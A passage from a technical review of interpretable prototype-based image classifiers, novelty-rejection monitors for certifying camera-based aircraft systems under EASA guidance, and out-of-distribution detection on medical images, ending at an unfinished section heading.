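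The RBF output layer makes the network's last step easy to follow, since the network chooses the class with the nearest centroid. The earlier layers, which determine where an input lands in feature space, are as hard to follow as in any other network. A centroid is also an average over many training examples, so it has no image to show a user.

Placing similar inputs close together would be more useful, if the network's distances matched what its users consider similar. But the gradient penalty that Cramer and Allen use works partly against this. In their experiment on two interlocking crescents, it kept the points within each class more spread out. With images, it would tend to preserve distances between pixel values and therefore keep apart two photographs of the same drone against different backgrounds.

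### Similar cases as grounds for a decision

Closeness in feature space does allow one kind of explanation, in which the system shows the training images whose features are nearest to those of the input. A user who sees five training images of quadcopters beside a new image can judge whether they are a good match. A nearest-neighbour detector already stores the features needed to find these images.

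Prototype networks build such comparisons into the classifier. The first to compare parts of images was ProtoPNet in 2019, according to Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers. ProtoPNet converts an image into a grid of feature lists, one for each patch. It compares each list z with a set of learned prototypes p:

similarity = ln[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)]

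The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is 4.6 at a distance of 0.01, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.10 at a distance of 10. For each prototype, the network takes the highest similarity anywhere in the image. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. For example, the score for "drone" might be twice the similarity to a rotor plus the similarity to a landing leg.

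Training has three stages. Gradient descent first adjusts the features and the prototypes. The program then replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real image that the system can display. Finally, the program refits the class weights. Cramer and Allen's network has no replacement stage, but an engineer could add one. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* that most deep prototype networks are related to RBF classifiers, so the two designs have much in common.

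A user can check ProtoPNet's final sum but cannot see why the earlier layers gave a patch and a prototype similar features. Prototypes are more helpful for correcting a network than for explaining it. If a "drone" prototype shows only sky, an engineer can remove it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a way to make such edits in real time. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users look for prototypes that mix two concepts, sort the patches by concept, and split the prototype accordingly.

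Later designs change how the network uses its prototypes. ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and ProtoPool shares them between classes. PIP-Net can abstain when no prototype matches confidently, which resembles novelty rejection. In one application to bone fractures, PIP-Net learned prototypes that correspond to a recognised fracture type. But Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype networks for medical images often learn irrelevant prototypes and have trouble capturing the region that matters.

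### Do people see the same similarities?

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested this in both directions with three networks trained on photographs of 200 bird species.

In the first test, they added noise of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 to parts of a photograph of a bird. People could not see the change, and the network still named the right species. But it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head.

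In the second, they heavily compressed the training images of half the species, as might happen when the data come from several sources. The networks then found strong matches in compressed test images, but the similarity dropped sharply for the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation did not show this.

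A working upper limit on how far features can move, as in the bi-Lipschitz condition, might reduce both problems, because both involve small changes in the pixels. Hoffmann and colleagues instead tried adversarial training and data augmentation, which made the networks more robust but less accurate.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of a new bird photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, perhaps partly because the scores barely varied. In one example, they all lay between 0.960 and 0.993. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. Judging by the reported p-values, each was based on only about ten data points, so they are weak evidence.

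Davoodi and colleagues ran a larger test, with photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept only those who passed a qualifying test. Participants saw two prototypes at a time, each beside the region the network had matched to it, and could accept either match, both or neither. In separate tests, they judged the prototypes themselves and tried to predict the network's answers. The table shows the results for four of the six prototype networks.

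| Network | Prototypes that people accepted | Matches that people accepted as similar | Network answers that people predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet designed to keep the concepts within each class distinct, had the best matches, but people accepted fewer than half of them.

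The high figures in the last column are less impressive than they look. Participants saw the ten prototypes that matched most strongly, each labelled with its class number, and had to guess which class the network chose. If seven of the ten belonged to class 12, they could answer correctly without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer, which was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird photographs. The test shows that people can follow the final sum, but not that they could predict the network's answer from the photograph alone.

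A prototype network can also be accurate when its matches are poor. TesNet classified about 88 per cent of the cat and dog images correctly with only one prototype for each of seven classes, although the prototypes looked little like the regions they matched. An image only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others. If an image of a drone is at distance 5 from the drone prototype and 6 from the bird prototype, the network will classify it correctly, even if it resembles neither. An RBF network with a suitable threshold would reject such an input, but the remaining matches might still look poor to a person.

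Results from 2026 are slightly more favourable. In *PiPS* (2026), which adds prototypes to networks that label every pixel, 26 people gave average ratings of 3.15 out of 5 for visual similarity, barely above the neutral score of 3, and 3.60 for whether the prototype's feature was present in the image. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to choose between an explanation based on the classes the network found most likely and one based on random classes. They chose the better match significantly more often than chance on ImageNet but did less well on bird species. Prototypes may therefore help more in telling a drone from a bird than in telling two models of drone apart.

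### How the builders of prototype networks have replied

Some researchers question whether a network should measure similarity as people do. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) retrains ProtoPNet to favour prototypes that people rate highly. It warns that human ratings may penalise features, such as texture and contrast, that confuse people but help the network classify correctly. This is a fair defence of the network's accuracy, but it also implies that such features make poor explanations.

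Others have tried to improve the prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that ProtoPNet's prototypes often highlighted the background when ProtoPNet used a newer type of network to compute its features. In the paper's examples, its own method instead picked out a bird's head, wings, tail and legs.

Developers do not always test their networks' explanations on people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two automatic measures of visual similarity in place of human judgements, which it describes as ideal but infeasible. Tests with people need not be expensive. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one study with 50 people, although they note that designing such studies takes time and expertise.

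### How far, but not in what respect

Even if people and networks agreed about similarity, a distance would not show how an input differs from a class, which a user needs to know. Suppose a feature space has one coordinate for colour and one for shape, with the drone centroid at (0, 0). A drone in an unusual colour might be at (3, 0) and a balloon at (0, 3). Both are at a distance of 3, so the network treats them alike, although only the balloon has the wrong shape. In a real network, the coordinates are not labelled as colour or shape.

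ProtoPNet narrows the comparison to one part of the image. But if it matches a patch to a picture of a rotor, the user still cannot tell whether shape, colour or texture made them similar. Some networks show several patches for each prototype, but the user has to guess what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates out the contribution of colour but not those of shape and texture, according to Elhadri and colleagues.

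### Rejecting poor explanations

If some explanations are poor, a system could withhold the predictions that come with them. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called REX, for explanations that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. REX trains a second classifier to recognise poor explanations from these scores and two automatic measures, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is whether the prediction depends on the features marked as important and not on the others. Stability is whether repeated runs of the explanation method give similar scores. If the estimated quality of an explanation is below a threshold, the system returns neither the prediction nor the explanation.

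Stradiotti and colleagues asked 175 people who watch and play football to judge a model's predictions and the explanations for them. The model had estimated the probability that each of 1,050 shots would result in a goal, using five features such as the distance to the goal and the position of the goalkeeper. Each participant judged 30 shots, so each shot had five judges. They first rated the prediction from 1 to 5. They then saw the explanation, rated how well it matched the one they would have given, and marked any features they thought the model had used wrongly.

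The researchers excluded 26 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks, and removed the explanations on which judges disagreed most, which left 718 explanations. They counted an explanation as poor if its average rating was below 3. Judges marked an average of 1.8 features as wrong in the poor explanations and 0.7 in the others.

REX ranked good explanations above poor ones with a modest AUROC of 0.64. A rule based on the model's confidence scored 0.46, and one based on distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.39, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. Unfamiliar inputs therefore did not tend to have poorer explanations in this test. If anything, people preferred the explanations of unfamiliar shots, perhaps because a shot from very long range is easy to explain.

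REX did better on five other data sets, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.99, but Stradiotti and colleagues simulated the human judgements for those data sets. They also based the quality labels partly on faithfulness and stability, which REX received as inputs, so this comparison favours REX. Neither test measured whether people made better decisions with the explanations REX accepted. Rejecting explanations that people dislike could also discard sound predictions that rest on unfamiliar reasoning.

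### Do examples and stated uncertainty improve decisions?

Explanations can persuade people even when the network is wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes believed 73 per cent of its correct predictions and 54 per cent of its incorrect ones. When shown explanations for four possible answers, they picked the right answer 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Participants who saw explanations from a heatmap method did so 71.2 per cent of the time. The participants were not bird experts and did not see the names of the species, so results for specialists such as clinicians may differ. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether prototypes improved decisions.

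*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes that comparison by reanalysing an earlier experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with help from a model. Some participants saw the two most similar examples, some a heatmap of important words and some a heatmap of random words. All three groups made better decisions than people without an explanation. Because even random highlighting helped, the improvement from examples may not come entirely from what they reveal about the model. People may have read the texts more carefully.

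Showing users a model's uncertainty has also had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three controlled studies. On visual puzzles, people who saw the model's probabilities had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most model errors, but no form of support was significantly better than showing the prediction alone. On logic problems, explanations written by a language model worked best, ahead of probabilities and expert-written explanations.

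The paper also calculates that, for the visual puzzles, selective automation would perform better than showing people extra information. Under this policy, the system decides some cases itself and leaves others to people. The result supports using uncertainty to decide who handles a case, as rejection does, rather than displaying it and letting people work out when to trust the model. However, the paper did not test people working under such a policy.

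## What would rejection contribute to certifying an aircraft system?

An aviation authority certifies an aircraft or a piece of equipment, not a neural network alone. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that the whole system will cause dangerous events rarely enough. Rejection can help because the system then relies less on the network's answers to unfamiliar inputs. The applicant also needs evidence about the component that decides when to reject and about whatever takes over afterwards, since the system now depends more on both.

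### The safety argument

If an aircraft finds the runway with a camera and a neural network, one hazard is that the network mistakes a highway for a runway and the aircraft descends towards it. The applicant for certification needs a target for how often this may happen. For large airliners, the usual limit is once in 10 million flight hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. A runtime monitor checks each image and rejects unfamiliar ones. After a rejection, a fallback takes over, such as the pilot or an automatic go-around (the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away).

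Suppose, purely for illustration, that the camera meets an unfamiliar input once per 1,000 flight hours. Half of these inputs would lead to a dangerous answer, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of them. The rate of dangerous answers that get through is

(1/1,000) × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

or 2.5 in 100,000. Without the monitor it would be 50 in 100,000, so the monitor prevents 95 per cent of these events. But if the target is 1 in 10 million, the rate is still 250 times too high. To meet the target, the monitor's miss rate would have to be

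10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 0.5) = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent

This is far beyond what the detectors described earlier can do. In the bell-curve example, the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would have to reject 60 per cent of familiar inputs, instead of 5 per cent, to catch all but 0.02 per cent of unfamiliar ones. To catch as many while rejecting only 1 per cent of familiar inputs, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99998.

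The applicant can also reduce the other two numbers. Better training data would make unfamiliar inputs rarer, and a cross-check, such as comparing the network's answer with a map of known runways, could make fewer answers dangerous. If the map check caught 99 per cent of the dangerous answers, the monitor could miss 2 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and the system would still meet the target. The applicant would have to show that the map check works that well, including when the monitor has failed.

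### How many tests would the monitor need?

If a monitor's true miss rate is 0.02 per cent, the probability that it catches all of n independent unfamiliar inputs is (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 15,000. An applicant whose monitor catches all 15,000 can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 0.02 per cent. With one miss, the same claim would require about 23,700 tests, and with two, about 31,500. The table shows how the number of tests required changes with the target, for the same rate of unfamiliar inputs and the same share of dangerous answers.

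| Target per flight hour | Highest miss rate | Tests needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | About 150 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | About 15,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0002% | About 1.5 million |

The applicant would have to stage or simulate most of these inputs, because at one per 1,000 flight hours, collecting 15,000 of them would take 15 million hours of flying. Frames from a single video would not count as independent tests.

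A harder problem is that the 95 per cent confidence applies in flight only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as those the aircraft will meet. Suppose the monitor always misses one kind of object, which makes up 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar inputs. Its miss rate is then at least 0.1 per cent, five times the limit, but it could still pass every test if the test set does not include that object. The applicant can collect pictures of balloons, kites and flooded runways, but some of the most dangerous inputs may be ones nobody thought of.

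### The fallback can fail too

The full calculation has two further terms:

total rate = [dangerous answers the monitor misses] + [rejections × chance that the fallback fails] + [dangerous errors on accepted familiar inputs]

In the example, a miss rate of 0.02 per cent leaves none of the target for the other two terms. If the applicant allocates half of the target to missed inputs, the miss rate has to be 0.01 per cent and the number of tests doubles to about 30,000.

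Even if the monitor rejects only the unfamiliar inputs, the fallback takes over once per 1,000 flight hours. It would have to fail dangerously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 takeovers to contribute less than 1 dangerous event in 10 million flight hours. False alarms can also be dangerous in an aircraft, because they trigger the fallback more often. If the monitor also rejected a familiar input once every 10 flight hours, the same fallback, at that failure rate, would contribute 1 dangerous event in 100,000 flight hours, 100 times the target.

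The fallback's failure rate also depends on when it has to act. A pilot who gets control at 2,000 feet in clear weather has plenty of time, but one who gets it a few seconds before touchdown has very little. If fog made the image unfamiliar, it may also keep the pilot from seeing the runway. The relevant failure rate is therefore the one on rejected cases, as it is for human reviewers.

Distance awareness does nothing for the last term, because those inputs are close to the training data.

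### Why the monitor and the network may fail together

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.05 assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss a dangerous input than a harmless one. That assumption is doubtful if the monitor uses features from the network it is checking. If feature collapse gives a highway nearly the same features as a runway, the network will classify the highway as a runway and the monitor will accept the classification.

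Suppose a monitor misses 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, and 500 of the 1,000 would lead to dangerous answers. If the misses are spread evenly, 25 of them are dangerous. If feature collapse causes all the misses and also makes the answers dangerous, all 50 misses are dangerous, and the rate of dangerous misses doubles to 5 in 100,000 flight hours.

The effect is larger when engineers combine several monitors. Two independent monitors that each miss 1.4 per cent of unfamiliar inputs would together miss about 0.02 per cent, which meets the target. About 210 tests of each monitor without a miss would be enough to demonstrate this, but only if the applicant can argue from the design that the monitors have little in common. If 10 per cent of each monitor's misses had a common cause and therefore coincided, the pair would miss about 0.16 per cent, eight times the limit. Measuring the joint miss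 rate directly would again require 15,000 tests.

Repeated looks at the same object raise the same difficulty, because an object that the network confuses with a runway in one video frame will probably look much the same in the next. If the monitor had a 5 per cent chance of missing the object in each frame, its chance of missing it in three frames running would be 0.0125 per cent only if the misses were independent.

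Engineers can make the parts of the system more independent. A monitor could take its features from a separate pretrained model, although glare or a dirty lens would still affect both the monitor and the network it checks. A radar would not share the camera's faults, and a check against a map would not depend on any image. Forsberg and colleagues include several such layers in their landing system. Independence may also reduce the applicant's work, because aviation guidance can allow less rigorous development of a component when an independent one guards against its failures.

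### Operating limits and training data

A novelty monitor compares inputs with the training data, but the certification authority approves a system for stated operating conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions in which the whole system works the "operational domain", and those in which its learned component works the "operational design domain" (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes processes for specifying both. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to land at night even though its camera network is approved only for daytime. After sunset, the network should reject every image and the pilot should handle the landing.

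The training data rarely covers exactly the conditions that the ODD allows. In the table, the ODD allows daylight landings in any season.

| | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | An ordinary approach in daylight. Rejection is a false alarm, unless the image is ambiguous. | A snow-covered runway, when all the training images came from summer. Rejection is the safe response, but it reveals a gap in the training data. |
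| Outside the ODD | Ten minutes after sunset, when the training images include some from dusk. Rejection is correct, but a novelty monitor would probably accept the image. | A moonless night, when the training images include none. Rejection is correct, and a novelty monitor should manage it. |

The snow-covered runway is a problem even if the fallback always works, because the system is required to be able to land there and can't. The applicant has to either collect winter images and retrain the network or take snow out of the ODD.

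The network might well give the right answer at dusk, since engineers may train it on dusk images so that it works reliably right up to sunset. But the applicant has tested the system only for daylight, so neither the applicant nor the authority has evidence about how often it fails at dusk. To reject these images, the system needs a separate check on the ODD limits. This check is simple and doesn't depend on the network's features, because a clock and the aircraft's position are enough to work out whether the sun has set.

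Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have combined both kinds of check and demonstrated them in flight. Their example is an air taxi that uses an onboard camera and machine learning to detect people on the ground as it approaches to land. The ODD monitor consists of several smaller monitors that supervise different operating parameters and detect OOD inputs, so it covers both the dusk case and the snow case. A flight demonstration can show that a monitor works on board, in real light and vibration, but it could hardly supply the thousands of independent unfamiliar inputs needed to establish a miss rate of 0.02 per cent.

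An ODD monitor also has to match the written ODD. DLR researchers have worked on automatically converting an ODD description into a monitor specification in the formal language RTLola. This removes one opportunity for human error and can expose assumptions that the engineers never wrote down. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) presents a wider framework that uses one model of the ODD for development, simulation and monitoring. Such tools work only for conditions that someone has listed, so they cannot add a balloon to the specification if nobody thought of it.

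### How much of the ODD have the tests covered?

An applicant also has to show that the tests cover the whole ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides this coverage into completeness and representativeness. Test data are complete if they include every combination of conditions in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. A test set with one landing for every combination of wind, light and season would be complete but would contain far too many winter storms to be representative. Representative data are needed to calculate a miss rate, while completeness ensures that rare but dangerous combinations are tested.

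In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), also from DLR, propose a way to measure completeness and apply it to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Five variables describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest and the system's previous advice. The researchers divided each variable into intervals, such as 30 feet of altitude or one second of time, which gave 55,296,000 combinations.

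They then reduced this number. They kept the intruder in level flight and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. Next they removed encounters in which the aircraft could not get dangerously close in the time left. With τ seconds to go, a collision risk exists only if the altitude difference is at most

100 feet + (53 feet per second × τ)

because 100 feet counts as dangerously close and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 53 feet per second. With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. After about 26 seconds, it exceeds the 1,500 feet that the ODD allows, so no further encounters drop out. Finally, they removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

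Their database of earlier simulations had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Before the last two reductions, it covered 6,455 of the 192,000, or 3.36 per cent. The share fell because the reductions removed more than two-thirds of the covered combinations. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were run for other purposes. But the figures show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage, since the database averaged about 300 rows for each of the 6,455 combinations. The method also lists every missing combination, so engineers can simulate those next.

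Stefani and colleagues say the reduction from 192,000 keeps every combination relevant to safety. The altitude limit supports this claim, because it assumes the aircraft may change its vertical speed as unfavourably as possible. But excluding aircraft that are moving apart assumes they will keep doing so. An aircraft 200 feet below an intruder and slowly descending could still climb into its path, and faulty advice from the network might be the reason. Tests without these encounters would miss that fault. The much larger reduction from 55 million also depends on a choice about what to study, since a real intruder can climb and the previous advice is one of the system's inputs.

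Complete coverage would still be weak evidence by itself, because a combination counts as covered after one test, even if the advice was wrong. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They add that covering the inputs does not cover the feature space, since feature collapse can still occur.

Engineers could record how often a distance-aware monitor rejects inputs in each combination of conditions. Frequent rejections inside the ODD would suggest that the training data covers those conditions poorly, as in the snow-covered runway example. A lack of rejections would be weaker evidence of good coverage, because feature collapse could also cause it.

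For a camera, ten conditions with ten intervals each give 10 billion combinations, and an image contains much that no list of conditions describes. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA that ended in 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested many existing methods for assessing completeness and representativeness. They applied them to speech recognition for air traffic control, the detection of damage to aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. No method could isolate even some of the more than 15 factors they had identified as influencing these properties. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed careful analysis by experts.

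### What EASA's texts ask for

EASA's interest in unfamiliar inputs goes back to two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first, completed in 2020, extended aviation's usual V-shaped development process, which goes down from requirements to detailed design and back up through tests, into a W-shaped one. The new process adds steps for managing data, training a model and verifying it before engineers install it on the aircraft's hardware.

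Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on the second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. They call a match between the inputs and the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteed performance on unseen data. On this view, the network's test results apply only to inputs like those in the test, so a monitor for OOD inputs helps make those results valid.

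According to the report, performance guarantees must also hold after the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft. Engineers often compress a network to run on smaller hardware, for example by rounding its weights. This can shift the distances between features, which matters for rejection thresholds, so they should test the monitor again on the final hardware. The report is a record of research and disclaims any bearing on future certification decisions.

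EASA developed these ideas in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, appeared in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems cooperate with them and can act under their supervision. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA anticipates that the test data will cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA doesn't specify how to demonstrate that level, but suggests dividing the ODD into small blocks and checking the data in each. Galibert and colleagues add that robustness in EASA's guidelines covers rare and extreme cases, OOD inputs and even adversarial inputs.

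The concept paper covers explainability under AI assurance, for explanations during development and after operations, and under human factors, for explanations during operation. The first kind would interest engineers and accident investigators. Rejection could contribute to both. An investigator could use a log of each rejected image, its distance from the training data and the most similar training images. A pilot close to the ground has no time to read such a log and needs a clear warning that the system has stopped guiding the aircraft.

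The concept papers are not binding. EASA writes that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", although EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. The first step towards formal rules was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, issued on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers data-driven systems and deals mainly with AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

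Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It extends the guidance to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to Level 3 systems, where the person may be "remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). At Level 1, a person already makes the decision, so if the system rejects an input, they decide without its help. At Level 3, there may be nobody to take over after a rejection, so the applicant needs an automatic fallback and evidence that it works.

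EASA (2026) also summarised its approach for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. It suggested questions that they could put to applicants, and several bear directly on rejection:

- What are the limits of the operational domain, and what should nobody use the system for?
- Does the validation evidence cover abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones?
- How will the operator detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment?
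- Is the expected human role realistic in abnormal operations?

A record of the monitor's rejection rate could partly answer the question about drift. The last question is a warning against using rejection to hand every difficulty to the pilot. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for training, alerts and a workable way to recover. It also asks that explanations allow users, organisations and authorities to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. A statement that an image is far from the training data explains a limitation, but not why the network mistook a highway for a runway.

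### Rules still in progress

The European rules were still incomplete in autumn 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said it was planned for 2026, but it was still to come when Ryan reported. The rules that EASA lists for the project extend well beyond aircraft design and include those on aircrew, air traffic control, drone traffic and aerodromes.

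A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing an industry process standard for developing learned components, which it plans to publish as both ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard would matter for rejection because engineers need to agree on how to develop a learned component before they can agree on how much credit to give its monitor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance, published in 2024, concentrates on the evidence that specific uses of AI would need and leaves broader standards for later, whereas EASA started with a general framework and will adapt it to each area. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty of aligning the two approaches partly to the agencies' very different rulemaking processes. The FAA's approach might settle sooner what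 a monitor must achieve in a camera landing system, but the answer might not apply to another product or satisfy EASA.

Applicants who do not want to wait can seek approval through a special condition, a set of extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has consulted on one for machine learning. Its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to EASA's first concept paper, from 2021, as a first set of usable guidance. A manufacturer that wanted credit for rejection under such a condition would have to agree with the authority on essentials for its own system, such as the miss rate, the test inputs and the degree of independence between the monitor and the network.

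## What do medical regulators require, and what happens when medical AI defers to clinicians?

A hospital can usually handle a rejected image more easily than an aircraft on final approach can, because a scan the network does not classify can wait for a radiologist. Medical researchers often call handing such cases to a clinician "deferral". It works only if the network refers the right cases and clinicians then judge them well.

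### How unfamiliar inputs arise in medicine

A medical network may receive images unlike its training data because a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients, because a patient has a disease the training data did not include, or because something spoils the image. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, assembled 14 sets of medical images to test whether networks can detect such inputs. They trained three networks on different tasks, then tested them on images increasingly different from the training data.

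| | Microscope slides | Gallbladder surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue | Name the surgical instrument, if there is one | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on MRI scans |
| Familiar content, altered images | Other slide scanners | Smoke from heated tissue | Another MRI scanner or type of MRI image |
| Near-OOD | Other cancers, some of them in dogs | Other instruments, including surgical robots operating on pigs | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans |
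| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with different stains | Bowel polyps and eye surgery | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

Whether a network should reject an altered image depends on whether it can still classify that image accurately. Gutbrod and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on X-rays, which might still be accurate on a low-contrast X-ray but probably not on a CT scan. They therefore count CT scans of the brain as near-OOD, although the patients and possible diagnoses are the same as for the MRI scans.

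Differences between patients may require a decision about each patient rather than each image. Mulder and colleagues cite work by Wong and colleagues, who used OOD detection to identify epilepsy patients for whom a seizure detector would not work well. A clinic could make that check once for each patient, before relying on the device, whereas a detector for new diseases has to check every scan.

### Distance and softmax confidence on medical images

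Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 scores for detecting unfamiliar images, all applied to an already trained network. The table shows the AUROC of six of them on near-OOD images, where the researchers see a high risk of misdiagnosis. ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far an image's features deviate in directions where the training data hardly vary.

| Score | Microscope slides | Gallbladder surgery | Brain scans | Average |
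|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.532 | 0.530 |

Distance-based scores were much better at detecting unfamiliar scans than softmax confidence, which was close to guessing. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 scans, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and sets its threshold to accept 95 per cent of the familiar ones. With either score, clinicians would review 49 familiar scans. At the average rates in this study, Mahalanobis distance computed from one layer would flag about 10 of the 20 unfamiliar scans, and softmax confidence about 2.

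Softmax confidence did badly partly because the networks sometimes assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. When the surgical network labelled an image "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 0.79 for familiar images and 0.94 for images from the robotic operations on pigs. The features of the pig-operation images with that label mostly lay close to those of real graspers. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the network tends to label any instrument "grasper" if it doesn't clearly belong to another class.

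Images from other fields of medicine were even harder for this network to detect. On bowel polyps and eye surgery, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.325, and Mahalanobis distance from one layer had 0.515. One reason is that the network gave the bowel images high scores for "no instrument". That answer is correct for a picture without an instrument, even though nobody trained the network for use in the bowel.

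Smoke was also difficult to detect. Even Mahalanobis distance from several layers reached an AUROC of only 0.650. The smoke was often away from the instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues think the network retained little information about those parts of the image. Rejecting such a frame might be a false alarm if the instrument is still clearly visible. A network that had to identify organs would probably be more affected by the same smoke.

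### Detecting a new scanner or a new disease

The near-perfect results for Mahalanobis distance from several layers are probably an upper bound, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the layer weights on unfamiliar images from the same collections as the test images.

This score also uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so it is good at detecting a change of equipment. On the microscope slides, it almost perfectly detected cells from a different species, scanner and institution, but it did much worse on a different type of cell when all three stayed the same. A new scanner and a new disease need different responses. Engineers can test the network on images from the new scanner before the hospital relies on it, whereas a clinician has to examine each patient who may have the new disease.

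This distinction may help explain why distance-based scores did poorly on brain signals in tests by Mulder and colleagues, where the unfamiliar signals came from the same people and equipment as the familiar ones. The overall difference between softmax confidence and nearest neighbours was not statistically significant. In two of the data sets, rest was significantly easier to detect as unfamiliar than a left-hand movement, probably because rest produces little or none of the brain activity associated with movement.

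Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to which detector a hospital should use. Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on class probabilities tended to do better on ImageNet, while feature-based scores did better on medical images. They suggest that medical images vary less and that medical networks have fewer classes, so the features of familiar images may be more tightly grouped. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both softmax-based and distance-based detectors get worse when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical imaging. Both findings can hold because a distance-based score can be much better than softmax confidence and still miss half of the unfamiliar scans.

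The comparison did not include networks trained to be distance-aware, such as SNGP or DUQ. Gutbrod and colleagues also describe an earlier competition on MRI and CT scans, in which no method was reliable enough for immediate clinical use.

### Letting AI decide some cases

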